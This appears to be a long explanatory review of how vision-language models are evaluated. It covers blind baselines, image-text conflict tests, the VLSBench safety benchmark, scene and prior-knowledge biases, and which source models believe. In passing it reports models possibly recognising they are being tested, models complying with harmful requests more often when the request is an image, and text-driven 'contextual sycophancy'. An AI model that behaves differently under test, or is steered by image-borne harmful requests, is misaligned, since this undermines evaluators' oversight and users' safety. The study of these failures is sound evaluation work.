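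| Model | Detergent, tea | Detergent, colour | Sugar, tea | Sugar, colour | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combines picture and request | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Reacts only to the words | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Adds a fixed amount for each | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

The interaction is the effect of the request with one picture minus its effect with the other. For the first model, it is (0.9 − 0.2) − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.6. The third model uses both inputs but has an interaction of 0, because it would raise its rating for the detergent box by the same amount whatever the user asked.

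A small interaction can appear just because effects are measured in probabilities. Suppose the odds of danger start at 1 to 9, and an alarming picture and an alarming request each multiply them by 6. The probabilities are then 0.1 with neither, 0.4 with one and 0.8 with both. The interaction is (0.8 − 0.4) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.1, even though each input has the same effect on the odds whether or not the other is present. An interaction of 0.6 is much harder to explain this way.

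### Making the sources disagree

In a conflict case, two sources support different answers, as when a photograph of a green banana has the caption "a ripe yellow banana". The evaluator records which source the answer agrees with, a measure known as modality following. This measure does not show why the model followed that source. For example, a model may follow the caption only because it cannot make out the banana's colour.

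Evaluators often keep only the questions that the model answers correctly from the image alone, but this filter also keeps lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60. It will guess about 15 correctly, so about 27 percent of the 55 questions that pass the filter are lucky guesses. If a caption changes one of those answers, it hasn't overridden anything the model saw. Requiring three correct answers in three attempts reduces the number of questions that pass by luck to about one, provided that the model guesses independently each time.

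The filter can also make a weak model look robust. Model A passes it on 90 of 100 questions and then follows a false caption on 45 of them, a rate of 50 percent. Model B passes on 30 and follows the caption on 9, a rate of 30 percent. B has the lower rate even though it passes the filter and then resists the caption on only 21 questions, compared with 45 for A. A fairer comparison would use the questions that both models pass and report how many each model failed at the filter.

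Testing with a single false caption also can't show whether a model's response depends on how strongly the text makes its claim. Evaluators can test this by varying the strength of the misleading context, from "it might be yellow" to "it is yellow" to "three botanists confirmed that it is yellow". If the model changes its answer 10 percent of the time after the weakest hint and 80 percent after the strongest, it is responding to the hint's strength, whereas a rate of 60 percent at every level indicates that it is reacting only to the presence of a hint.

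The test needs a neutral sentence as a baseline, because models sometimes change an answer when asked again. If 8 percent of answers change after a neutral sentence and 30 percent after a misleading one, the misleading content accounts for 22 percentage points. The test also needs some true hints, because otherwise a model that ignores all text would get the best score. Changing an answer can also be correct. A model that is 90 percent sure of green should, by the rule for combining evidence, switch once the text favours yellow by more than 9 to 1, and three botanists may well be that reliable. The evaluator therefore has to decide and state which source the model should have followed.

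### Giving the same evidence in another form

A chess position can appear as a picture of a board or as a line of letters and digits. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses problems from four domains that have both established visual and textual notations, so each problem contains the same information in either form. The 21 models tested often did worse on images than on text, and a model's answers to the two forms of a problem agreed relatively rarely.

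Agreement on individual problems matters because a model can get the same score in both forms while solving different problems. If it solves 70 of 100 problems in each form, the number it solves in both could be anywhere from 40 to 70. A gap between the forms shows that the form of the evidence affects the answer, but it doesn't identify the cause. The image encoder may lose a detail, or the model's training may have included far more of the text notation.

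Evaluators can replace an image with a written description to help distinguish errors in seeing from errors in reasoning. If a model misses the danger in a photograph but recognises it in "a bowl of powder beside an open box of detergent", it can reason about the danger and probably failed to identify what the photograph showed. If it misses the danger in both, its reasoning may be at fault, or the description may have left out a relevant fact.

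Descriptions can also make a test too easy by singling out the relevant detail. A photograph of a kitchen may contain forty objects, but a model given a caption that names the detergent box no longer has to work out which one matters. Ye and colleagues guarded against this by using captions produced without reference to the question, and a set of scenes met their standard only if those captions were not enough to answer it. *SAW-Bench* (2026), a test of situated awareness, includes a blind baseline and a "Socratic model", a language model that works from another model's descriptions. If the Socratic model gets most of the full score, the test requires little direct looking.

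### When the words give away the danger

Safety tests have had a particular problem with blind baselines, because the text of a request can reveal the danger without the picture. For example, a request for help with a shooting is unsafe with or without a picture of a gun. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, called this visual safety information leakage and measured it in four existing benchmarks. They had an AI judge rate each request with and without its picture, then counted the harmful pairs whose text alone the judge rated harmless.

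| Benchmark | Harmful pairs, Llama Guard (%) | Harmful only with the image (%) | Harmful pairs, GPT-4o (%) | Harmful only with the image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80 | 0.40 | 75.15 | 4.95 |
| JailbreakV | 65.36 | 0.36 | 89.64 | 3.57 |
| HarmBench, multimodal part | 30.91 | 0.91 | 56.36 | 4.36 |
| VLSafe | 91.35 | 0.27 | 99.55 | 0 |

The figures from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, are weak evidence, because a judge that ignores pictures would produce a gap near zero on any benchmark. In a later check, the same version of Llama Guard caught only 5 of 100 unsafe answers to requests whose danger was in the picture. GPT-4o's figures are more credible, and in them the harmful pairs that needed their image still made up no more than 8 percent of the total.

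Leakage makes safety training look better than it is. Hu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open model, to respond safely using about 3,000 text examples and no pictures. Its safety rate on SafeBench rose from 51 to 96 percent, almost the same rate as the best method that used pictures.

VLSBench was designed so that the text of each request would be harmless without its picture. GPT-4o described some dangerous scenes and wrote requests to go with them, and Qwen2-VL-72B, a large open model, wrote other requests for existing pictures. GPT-4o then rewrote the requests to remove wording that revealed the harm. For example, a question about growing marijuana for profit became a request for instructions to get a good harvest from "this plant". An image generator drew the scenes GPT-4o had described, GPT-4o removed pairs that did not match or were not harmful, and people reviewed the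 rest. The final set has 2,241 pairs covering violence, crime, self-harm, sexual content, hate and privacy.

An answer counts as safe if it is a refusal or includes a suitable warning. LLaVA-1.5-7B was safe on 6.6 percent of the pairs, GPT-4o on 21.4 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 49.8 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 94.7 percent, which Hu and colleagues say is probably due to a screening step before the model. On these pairs, text-only training raised LLaVA's score only to 14 percent, while three methods that used pictures reached 21 to 35 percent.

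Hu and colleagues conclude that requests without leakage call for training with pictures, but their results for Qwen2-VL-7B make the case less clear. On a benchmark designed to defeat text-only training, that method raised the model's score from 13.8 to 67.4 percent, while training with pictures raised it to 78.4 percent. Text-only training therefore achieved 83 percent of the gain from training with pictures.

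One explanation is that training made the model more cautious about everything. VLSBench cannot rule this out, because every pair in it is unsafe and a model that always gave a warning would score 100 percent. The same doubt applies to Claude's score and to LLaVA's, which rose to 44.5 percent on a sample of 500 pairs when a prompt told it to consider the picture and then the safety of the request. MSSBench, by contrast, pairs each request with a safe scene and an unsafe one.

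The blind test on VLSBench shows that a safety rate can mislead when a benchmark has no safe items. On 200 pairs, Qwen2-VL-7B was safe 16 percent of the time with the picture and 29.5 percent without it, while its refusals rose from 1 to 19.5 percent. The model probably refused because the picture was missing, not because it judged danger better without seeing it, and the scoring counts any refusal as safe. Replacing pictures with captions raised Qwen2-VL-7B's safety rate from 16 to 22.5 percent but lowered InternVL2.5-8B's from 17 to 11.5 percent. Hu and colleagues' claim that captions make multimodal models safer therefore holds for only one of the two they tested.

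### Problems with the material and the marking

An image generator made 63 percent of the pictures in VLSBench. Qwen2-VL-72B checked each one against its description and had mismatches redrawn up to three times. This process favours pictures in which a model can easily find the dangerous object, whereas in a real photograph an object such as a syringe may be partly hidden. Generated pictures may also contain oddities that confuse a model, so without a comparison on photographs, it is uncertain whether they make the test easier or harder.

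If a single model writes the text for a test, the test will reflect that model's patterns of wording. The instructions given to GPT-4o for VLSBench included examples that replaced an object's name with a vague phrase such as "this plant" or "this mechanical device". If the finished requests follow this pattern, a model could learn to give a warning whenever the wording is vague, without using the image. The same problem arises when one model writes all the misleading captions for a conflict test. It would help to use several writers and to check whether a text-only classifier can separate the misleading captions from the accurate ones.

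AI judges make mistakes that can change a ranking. GPT-4o judged the answers on VLSBench, including its own. It was stricter than people on 200 of its own answers, rating 18.5 percent as safe, while people rated 23 percent as safe. For Llama 3.2 11B Vision, it rated 25 percent as safe and people rated 22 percent. GPT-4o's ratings therefore put Llama ahead by 6.5 percentage points, while people's ratings put GPT-4o ahead by 1. With samples this small, chance could account for either difference. Guo and colleagues gave their judge, Claude Opus 5, less discretion by having it mark each criterion in a written list as met or unmet.

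Some questions have no reliable right answer. Yuan and colleagues found 695 questions that all 12 of their screening models failed, and human reviewers judged 27.8 percent of these defective because the recorded answer was wrong, the question was ambiguous, or the scoring software rejected correct answers. Guo and colleagues kept a question only if three reviewers agreed with its author, which left 522 of 3,466 questions. Requiring unanimity makes the marking fairer, but it removes the cases on which careful people disagree. Many judgments of danger are cases of this kind, and a system's score on the clear cases may not show how well it handles them.

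### What developers publish

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. The model generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The section describes no run without the images and no matching requests with harmless images. OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant also has a vision section with image input tests.

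OpenAI comes closer to testing the use of context with conversations about self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals the danger but the whole conversation can. It ran these conversations with and without a safeguard that adds safety signals from the user's other conversations, which directly tests whether the added context helps. OpenAI also measures how often Astra refuses legitimate requests, so a model that refused everything would not look good overall. A further caveat about its alignment tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested.

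Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on ambiguous context and separate tests with difficult harmful requests and difficult harmless ones. Anthropic's capability tests for Claude Opus 5 include multimodal and computer-use tasks.

A safe-response rate on disallowed image requests, like the one in Astra's vision section, has the same weakness as VLSBench. It could rise because the model interprets images better, becomes more sensitive to suspicious wording, or refuses more often in general. Running the same requests without images, and again with harmless images, would help separate these explanations.

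## How do the surrounding scene and prior knowledge change what a model reports seeing?

Objects occur together in regular ways. Kettles are common in kitchens and rare in garages, so a model that recognises a kitchen already has some evidence about which objects are in it. This evidence helps it name unclear objects, but causes errors when an object is out of place or an expected one is missing.

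Suppose someone has left a bicycle helmet on a kitchen counter, where kettles are 50 times as common as helmets. If the picture shows a rounded grey blur that could equally be either, "kettle" is a reasonable answer, though wrong. If the picture is sharp and its details are 10,000 times as likely for a helmet as for a kettle, the rule for combining evidence gives odds of 200 to 1 for a helmet. A model that still reports a kettle is giving the kitchen setting far too much weight.

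### How much one object reveals about its scene

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, measured how strongly models associate objects with scenes. They showed two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B, 2,392 objects from 1,004 photographs, each alone on a grey background. The models had to choose which of eight scenes each object came from, such as a kitchen, a bathroom or a forest. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. LLaVA was right 58.6 percent of the time and InternVL 53.4 percent. When shown the whole photograph, they were right 96 to 97 percent of the time.

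Many of the wrong answers were plausible. When the researchers accepted any scene in which that kind of object appeared in their data, both models scored about 85 percent. This standard is generous, since some objects are found in almost any room.

Objects found mainly in one kind of scene were the most informative. A stove is specific to kitchens, for example, while a wall appears in nearly every kitchen but also in every other room. A one-standard-deviation increase in this specificity roughly doubled the odds that a model chose the right scene, with frequency, size and object type held constant.

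The models could infer the scene from an object they had misidentified. When LLaVA named the object incorrectly, it still chose the right scene 41.8 percent of the time.

Removing the scene lowered InternVL's accuracy at naming the object from 91 to 76 percent but raised LLaVA's from 62 to 71 percent. The comparison has two weaknesses. Each wrong option was an object typical of a different scene, so a model that recognised a kitchen could pick the only kitchen object on the list without finding it in the picture. The prompt for the full photographs also did not point out the target, so LLaVA may have done better with the cut-outs because they showed only the target.

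### Objects that fit the scene and objects that do not

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) took photographs of everyday places and used an image editor to replace one object in each with others of similar real-world size, keeping the rest of the scene. The new objects had high, medium or low relatedness to the scene, which the researchers estimated from the meanings of the words. In one office, a large piece of ham replaced a laptop. The set has 18,395 images. Six open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters received the object's coordinates and had to name it.

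The models named about 80 percent of the original objects, 50 percent of the highly related replacements and 40 percent of the less related ones. Accuracy stayed at about 80 percent when the editor replaced an object with another of the same kind, so editing alone does not explain the drop. Poor fit with the scene accounts for only about 10 percentage points of it. Accuracy fell by the other 30 points even when the replacements suited the scene, perhaps because they were less familiar or harder to name.

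The researchers then added visual noise to the object, its surroundings or the whole picture. When an object fitted the scene poorly, adding noise to its surroundings improved accuracy, and more noise improved it further. The scene had therefore been interfering with recognition of a clearly visible object. Moderate noise in the surroundings also improved accuracy for objects that fitted, possibly because it made the target stand out, so conflict with the scene may not explain all of the improvement for poorly fitting objects.

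Merlo and colleagues also conclude that a clear scene helps models name a fitting object that is hard to see, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence of distraction. When moderate noise covered only the object, accuracy was about 50 percent for the originals and close to zero for the replacements. However, accuracy on the originals was also about 50 percent when the noise covered the whole picture, so the clear scene made little difference at that noise level. Results from one model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, support the conclusion better. When it correctly named an obscured object, its answers were closer in meaning to the name of the scene than they were without noise, which suggests that it was using the scene to guess.

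### Missing objects that are present and reporting objects that are not

Expectations about a scene can cause a model to miss an unexpected object or to report an expected one that is absent. The second error is usually called object hallucination. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested for both errors with yes-or-no questions. In its examples, GPT-5 failed to report a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

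The researchers took 50 questions from POPE, an older test of object hallucination, and kept the photographs but changed the objects they asked about. For a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle in the picture instead of a bat, and for a rural scene with a cow, they asked about an absent sheep instead of an absent truck. Four models, including GPT-5, fell from 96–100 percent correct to 56–60 percent. Because the images were the same, the researchers attribute the drop to the mismatch between object and scene. But the new objects could also have been smaller or harder to recognise, and 50 questions is a small sample.

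The full benchmark has 2,000 questions. Half are about objects that are present but that GPT-5 judged unlikely when given a list of the larger objects in the picture. The other half are about absent objects that CLIP, a model that scores how well images and text match, rated as plausible in a similar photograph.

| Model | Present objects missed (%) | Absent objects reported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.1 | 11.4 |
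| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.5 | 15.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 18.5 | 32.4 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, an object detector | 8.3 | 44.9 |

Models that missed fewer objects reported more absent ones, so GPT-5's hallucination rate is low partly because it answers yes less readily. A model that relied only on the scene would get nearly every question wrong, since the objects present are unlikely in their scenes and the absent ones are plausible. These models must therefore have based most of their answers on evidence for the objects themselves.

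The present objects came from the smaller half of those in each picture, which makes them harder to find regardless of the scene. Li and colleagues therefore compared objects in the same size category. GPT-5 found 94 percent of large objects in POPE and 84 percent in ORIC. For small objects, it found 78 percent in POPE and 68 percent in ORIC. These 10-point differences estimate the effect of an unexpected setting better than the 40-point drop in the pilot, although the objects may still differ in other ways.

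### From cows on beaches to extra legs

Before multimodal models became common, researchers already knew that image-recognition systems could rely too much on backgrounds. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that a system could identify cows in pastures but often failed on cows at the beach. Systems trained on pictures from some wildlife cameras also did much worse at new locations. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) separated objects from their backgrounds and showed that classifiers did better than chance using the background alone. Backgrounds chosen to mislead a classifier made it misclassify up to 87.5 percent of images, even though it could recognise the objects. More accurate classifiers tended to depend less on the background.

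Those classifiers learned from labelled pictures and chose from a fixed list of categories. Current models handle a much wider range of objects, and GPT-5's 84 percent on large, unexpected objects suggests that it would usually recognise a cow on a beach. But these models also learn facts from text, such as how many legs a cow has, and those facts can affect what they report about an object they have recognised.

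Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested whether prior knowledge changes what models report seeing by altering pictures of familiar subjects. They added a third leg to birds, a fifth leg to mammals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and changed flags, chessboards, game boards and optical illusions. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17 percent correct overall and only 2 percent on animal legs. Across all the altered pictures, 76 percent of their answers would have been right for the normal version.

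Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38 percent and cut the share of answers describing the normal version to 35 percent, so the background had been strengthening the models' expectations. A pattern within the picture could also create expectations. In grids invented for the test, one cell broke a pattern that the others followed, and 43 percent of the models' answers about that cell matched the pattern.

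To find out whether the image encoder lost the extra leg, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output in a small model, LLaVA-OneVision with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95 percent accuracy, but the full model answered "four" for 99 percent of the five-legged animals. The encoder's output therefore contained the information. However, the classifier had 5,598 training pictures for this one distinction, so its accuracy does not show that the full model had learned to use that information.

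### Newer models on altered pictures

Later models have improved unevenly. GPT-5 scored 31 percent on the same test, with 85 percent on chess pieces but only 5 percent on animal legs. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a car with four wheels and the same car with six. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and were tested with reasoning switched off.

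Average accuracy was 91.6 percent on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9 percent, but got only 47.5 percent on the altered ones, compared with 64.6 percent for the open model Gemma 4 31B. People scored 98.9 percent on the ordinary pictures and 97.5 percent on the altered ones. These human scores come from a majority vote of 25 people per picture, which corrects many individual mistakes.

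Most of the models' errors reflected prior knowledge. When the models answered wrongly, they gave the normal count 77 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so recognising the subject in the picture was enough to cause the error. Limited counting ability also contributed, since accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69 percent when the correct count was two to 20 percent when it was seven or more.

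The higher scores in this test do not show that newer models have largely overcome the problem. Alzahrani and colleagues gave the models four options and often changed the count by more than one, while Vo and colleagues added one leg and asked for a number. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### When an expectation is justified

Despite these results, a model is sometimes right to let prior knowledge override visual evidence. Suppose a model's reading of the legs in a photograph is 95 percent reliable, and one dog in 10,000 has five legs. If the model reads five legs, the evidence favours five by 19 to 1, but the prior odds favour four by about 10,000 to 1. Combined, these make four more than 500 times as likely as five, so the model should report four.

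Relying on prior knowledge is more reasonable when a part seems to be missing than when there seems to be an extra one. If an ordinary photograph shows a dog with three visible legs, the fourth is probably behind another leg. An extra leg has no such everyday explanation. This may help explain why the models in *CounterCount* gave the normal count for 64 to 67 percent of pictures with a part removed, but only 22 to 36 percent of those with parts added. However, the researchers had checked that the altered area was fully visible, so a model that examined it closely had much better evidence than a typical photograph provides.

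Alzahrani and colleagues ran a clearer test by telling the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. If 10 percent of pictures of four-legged animals show five legs, the prior odds for four are 9 to 1, and a 95 percent reliable reading of five should be enough to change the answer to five. Yet the warning raised average accuracy on altered pictures by only 4.3 points, to 53.8 percent. Either the models read the pictures much less reliably than people do, or the warning did not shift the models' prior odds enough. Either would be a fault, because the pictures are clear and people can count what they show almost perfectly.

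For the blurred kettle, however, guessing from the kitchen is sensible if the user wants the most probable name and the answer makes clear that it is a guess. *COOCo* could not test whether models make this clear, because it prompted them only for the object's name.

### What the remedies achieve and what they cost

*CounterCount* compared four remedies that do not require retraining.

| Remedy | Models tested | Gain on altered pictures (points) | What it requires |
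|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that images may be altered | 16 | 4.3 | One instruction |
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 | The location of the parts |
| Reasoning before answering | 4 | 3.8 | Up to 16,384 extra tokens |
| Increasing attention to the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 | Their location and access to the model's internals |

The attention method adds log α to the scores of the relevant image tokens before the model turns the scores into weights. With α = 2, a relevant token's weight rises from 0.24 to 0.39 and the other tokens' weights fall. The researchers tried 12 settings and reported the best one for each model, so the 3.3-point gain is an upper estimate for those settings. The gain also depends on hand-drawn boxes, which an ordinary user would not have.

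The warning had little effect on ordinary pictures, so it is the least risky option. Hiding the surroundings seems riskier, since InternVL's score for naming objects dropped 15 points without the scene. A small loss on ordinary pictures can outweigh a larger gain on altered ones when altered pictures are rare. Suppose a remedy adds 4.3 points of accuracy on altered pictures and loses 0.1 on ordinary ones. If one picture in 1,000 is altered, overall accuracy falls by about 0.1 points. In a factory inspection where 20 percent of products have a missing or extra part, overall accuracy rises by about 0.8 points.

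Training can achieve more, but its effects are also uneven. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions about objects that were present but unexpected, or expected but absent. The model's rate of reporting absent objects fell from 15.3 to 10.2 percent, but its rate of missing present ones fell only from 25.5 to 24.1 percent, so most of the benefit came from rejecting plausible objects. There was no sign of a general loss in performance, as the model improved from 87.5 to 90.5 on AMBER, a test of objects, attributes and relations, and stayed at about 69 to 70 on HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions. However, Li and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original, with and without step-by-step prompting, so training on 600 ordinary questions might have produced some of the same gain.

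In the study by Vo and colleagues, models with special training in counting did much better at counting animal legs. Moondream-2B, a small open model, scored 74 percent, compared with an average of 2 percent for the five large commercial models. But on the patterned grids it scored zero, while the commercial models averaged 22 percent.

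## Which source does a model believe when image and text disagree?

A model's prior knowledge can lead it to contradict a clear picture even when nothing in the input is misleading. Often the input also contains text about the picture, such as a caption, a patient's record, a retrieved web page, a sign in the scene or an assumption built into the question. If the text contradicts the picture, the right answer depends on how reliable each source is.

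### Weighting sources by reliability

Statistics has a standard rule for combining two measurements of the same quantity. If one source reports x₁ with error variance σ₁² and another reports x₂ with error variance σ₂², the rule weights each report by the inverse of its variance:

combined estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

variance of the combined estimate = 1 ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a robot's camera measures the distance to a cup as 84 cm, with a standard deviation of 4 cm, and its depth sensor measures it as 90 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The inverse variances are 1/16 and 1/4, so the depth sensor gets four times the weight of the camera. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 84 + 0.8 × 90 = 88.8 cm, and its standard deviation is about 1.8 cm, lower than that of either sensor alone.

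The rule assumes that neither source has a consistent bias, that their errors are independent, and that both measure the same cup. If the camera had reported 30 cm, the formula would give 78 cm, which matches neither reading. With a gap that large, one sensor has probably detected a different object, and the robot should find out which one instead of averaging.

Contradictory claims are more like this second case. If a photograph shows a red car and the caption describes a blue one, the average is a purple car, which neither source supports. The model should instead use each source's reliability to choose an answer and decide how confident to be in it. Suppose the car must be red or blue, and both are equally likely beforehand. The model reads colours correctly in 90 percent of such photographs, and such captions are correct 80 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the picture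 favours red by 9 to 1 and the caption favours blue by 4 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 4 for red, so the model should answer "red" with 69 percent confidence. If the captions were correct 95 percent of the time, the odds would be 19 to 9 for blue.

### Uncertainty and inherent preference

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, tested whether a model's uncertainty about each source predicts which one it follows. They gave the model one source at a time with the question, and calculated the entropy of its answer from the probability p that it assigned to each possible token:

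H = −Σ p × log p

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the model spreads the probability over more tokens. With natural logarithms, 90 percent on "red" and 10 percent on "orange" gives 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. The researchers then compared the entropy from the text, Hₜ, with the entropy from the image, Hᵥ:

relative uncertainty = 2 × (Hₜ − Hᵥ) ÷ (Hₜ + Hᵥ)

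Relative uncertainty ranges from −2 to 2, and a negative value means that the model is more certain with only the text than with only the image. Each model has a balance point, the relative uncertainty at which it follows the text half the time, and the paper treats this as the model's inherent preference. A balance point below zero indicates a preference for images, because the text has to be clearly easier than the image before the model follows both equally often.

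Suppose the text entropy is 0.4 and the image entropy is 1.2. The relative uncertainty is 2 × (−0.8) ÷ 1.6 = −1.0, so the text is easier for the model. A model with a balance point of 0 would usually follow the text. A model with a balance point of −1.3 prefers images and would still tend to follow the image, because −1.0 is above its balance point. The text entropy would have to fall below about 0.25 for this model to become more likely to follow the text.

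The main experiment used 400 sets of drawings of coloured shapes, each with texts that gave the target shape a different colour. The harder drawings had a small target among as many as 70 other shapes. The harder texts required the model to infer the colour, for example from a comparison to a butterfly's wings. All six models tested, from the open LLaVA and Qwen families, became steadily less likely to follow the text as its relative uncertainty rose. The balance points were near or above zero for the LLaVA models and below zero for the Qwen models.

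Qwen2-VL followed the image more often overall than Qwen2.5-VL did, because the image was easier for Qwen2-VL than the text on more of the items. But when uncertainty was separated from preference, Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images, as its lower balance point shows.

The researchers also extracted the leading answer after each layer. Near the balance point, it tended to switch between the colour in the picture and the colour in the text. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it switched 1.43 times on average when the relative uncertainty was within 0.5 of the balance point, and 0.71 times otherwise. The case above, at −1.0 with a balance point of −1.3, would fall within that range. When the text described a different shape, and so did not contradict the picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B switched only 0.35 times on average.

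"Inherent" is too strong for this preference, because the balance points moved considerably when the researchers used other datasets, including questions about objects and positions in photographs. Relative uncertainty also doesn't show how uncertain the model is overall. Entropies of 0.004 and 0.012 give the same −1.0 as 0.4 and 1.2, although in the first case the model is almost sure of both answers. The downward trend still held in both the high-entropy and low-entropy halves of the data.

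A more basic problem is that entropy measures how certain the model is about what a source asserts, not how likely the source is to be true. "The square is blue" produces low entropy whether the writer was careful or careless. A model that follows the source with lower entropy will therefore be easiest to mislead with false statements in plain language. Ideally, the model would weight each source by how often such sources are right.

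### How stable the preference is

Many studies count how often a model follows each source. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* with 20 models and 2,000 photographs, each paired with a text that contradicted it. The models answered at least 95 percent of the questions correctly when they had only one of the two sources. When they had both, most followed the text more often than the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B followed the picture in 13.4 percent of the cases in which it consistently followed one source. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 followed the picture more often than the text, and within each family the larger models did so more often than the smaller ones.

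Instructing the models to rely on either the image or the text changed how much they favored each source, as did further training on conflicting inputs. The researchers also found that the two instructions produced distinct patterns in the models' internal vectors. They report that shifting the vectors toward one of these patterns, a method known as steering, strengthens the chosen preference without retraining and improves results on several tasks.

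Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, give reason to doubt that such preferences belong to the model alone. They presented the same written passage either as text or as an image of that text, so both forms contained identical evidence. Each passage contradicted an answer that the model had given from memory five times out of five. For each form, the researchers recorded how often the model adopted the passage's answer on all three attempts, and then calculated a gap:

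gap = 100 × (image rate − text rate) ÷ (image rate + text rate)

A model should adopt a passage's answer equally often whether the passage is shown as text or as an image, giving a gap of zero, because only the form of the evidence changes. On ConflictQA, one of two datasets, the gap was 42.86 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning it adopted the passage's answer 2.5 times as often when the passage was an image. The gap was 15.29 for GPT-5.4 and between −9.2 and 4.1 for all ten open models. GPT-4o favoured images on ConflictQA and text on the other dataset.

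The differences were much larger when a model received a text passage and an image passage that each supported a different wrong answer. A positive gap in this table means the model followed the image more often.

| Model | Gap with the image first | Gap with the text first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.41 | 84.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.80 | 63.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −68.98 | 73.82 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93.03 | 58.77 |
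| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −81.64 | −85.65 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B mostly followed whichever passage came last. Reversing the order changed whether the model favoured the image or the text for 8 of the 13 models on these questions and for 6 of 13 on the other dataset. On that other dataset, where the two passages were nearly identical apart from the answer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured the image in both orders. Two evaluators who each tested a single order on a single dataset could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

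The way software prepares an image also affects which source a model believes. When Lee and colleagues divided Qwen2.5-VL's images into 336-pixel views, as LLaVA does, the model's gap on single passages fell from 9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's −34.92. One plausible reason is that the letters became harder to read, which would fit the finding that models rely less on a source when they are less certain about it. The experiment did not test this.

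These inconsistencies also have consequences outside conflict tests. In a safety test, three open models complied with harmful requests about 7 percentage points more often on average when the whole request was given as an image.

Attempts to correct the imbalance had mixed results. Telling the models to consider both sources moved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gap closer to zero in both orders, but raised GPT-5.4's gap from 1.80 to 71.26 when the image came first. Steering Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards text lowered its gap from 77.77 to 60.00 with the text first and from −38.64 to −86.96 with the image first, so the difference between the two orders grew from 116 to 147 points. Fine-tuning on conflicting evidence modestly reduced this difference, from 143 to 119 points.

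Steering can move a model towards text or images, but it does not help the model identify which source is right in a particular case. A model with a gap of zero may still be unable to do this, since choosing between the sources at random would also produce a gap of zero.

### False text beside an unusual picture

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested a remedy for what they call "contextual sycophancy", in which accompanying text overrides what a picture shows. The remedy withholds the text until the model has described the picture. Their test has 998 cases, half with AI-generated pictures of odd scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave, and half with ordinary photographs. For each picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, the answer the picture supports, and three accompanying sentences, one true, one false and one irrelevant. For the odd pictures, the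 false sentence described the scene people would normally expect.

When GPT-5.1 received an odd picture together with a false sentence, it answered 7.9 percent of the questions about such pictures correctly, even though the prompt told it to prioritise the picture in a conflict. Splitting the task into two calls to the same model raised its accuracy to 84.2 percent. In the first call, the model received the picture and the question, described what it saw and stated its confidence. In the second, it received this description, the question and the sentence, with instructions for resolving any conflict.

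| Model | Picture only (%) | Picture and false text together (%) | Two steps, text in both (%) | Two steps, text only in the second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 66.7 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

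Withholding the text accounts for only part of GPT-5.1's improvement. The two-step procedure raised its accuracy by 56 points even when the text was present in both steps, and withholding the text from the first step added another 20.5 points. Withholding it added 3 to 8 points for four of the other models and lowered Kimi K2.5's accuracy by 5 points.

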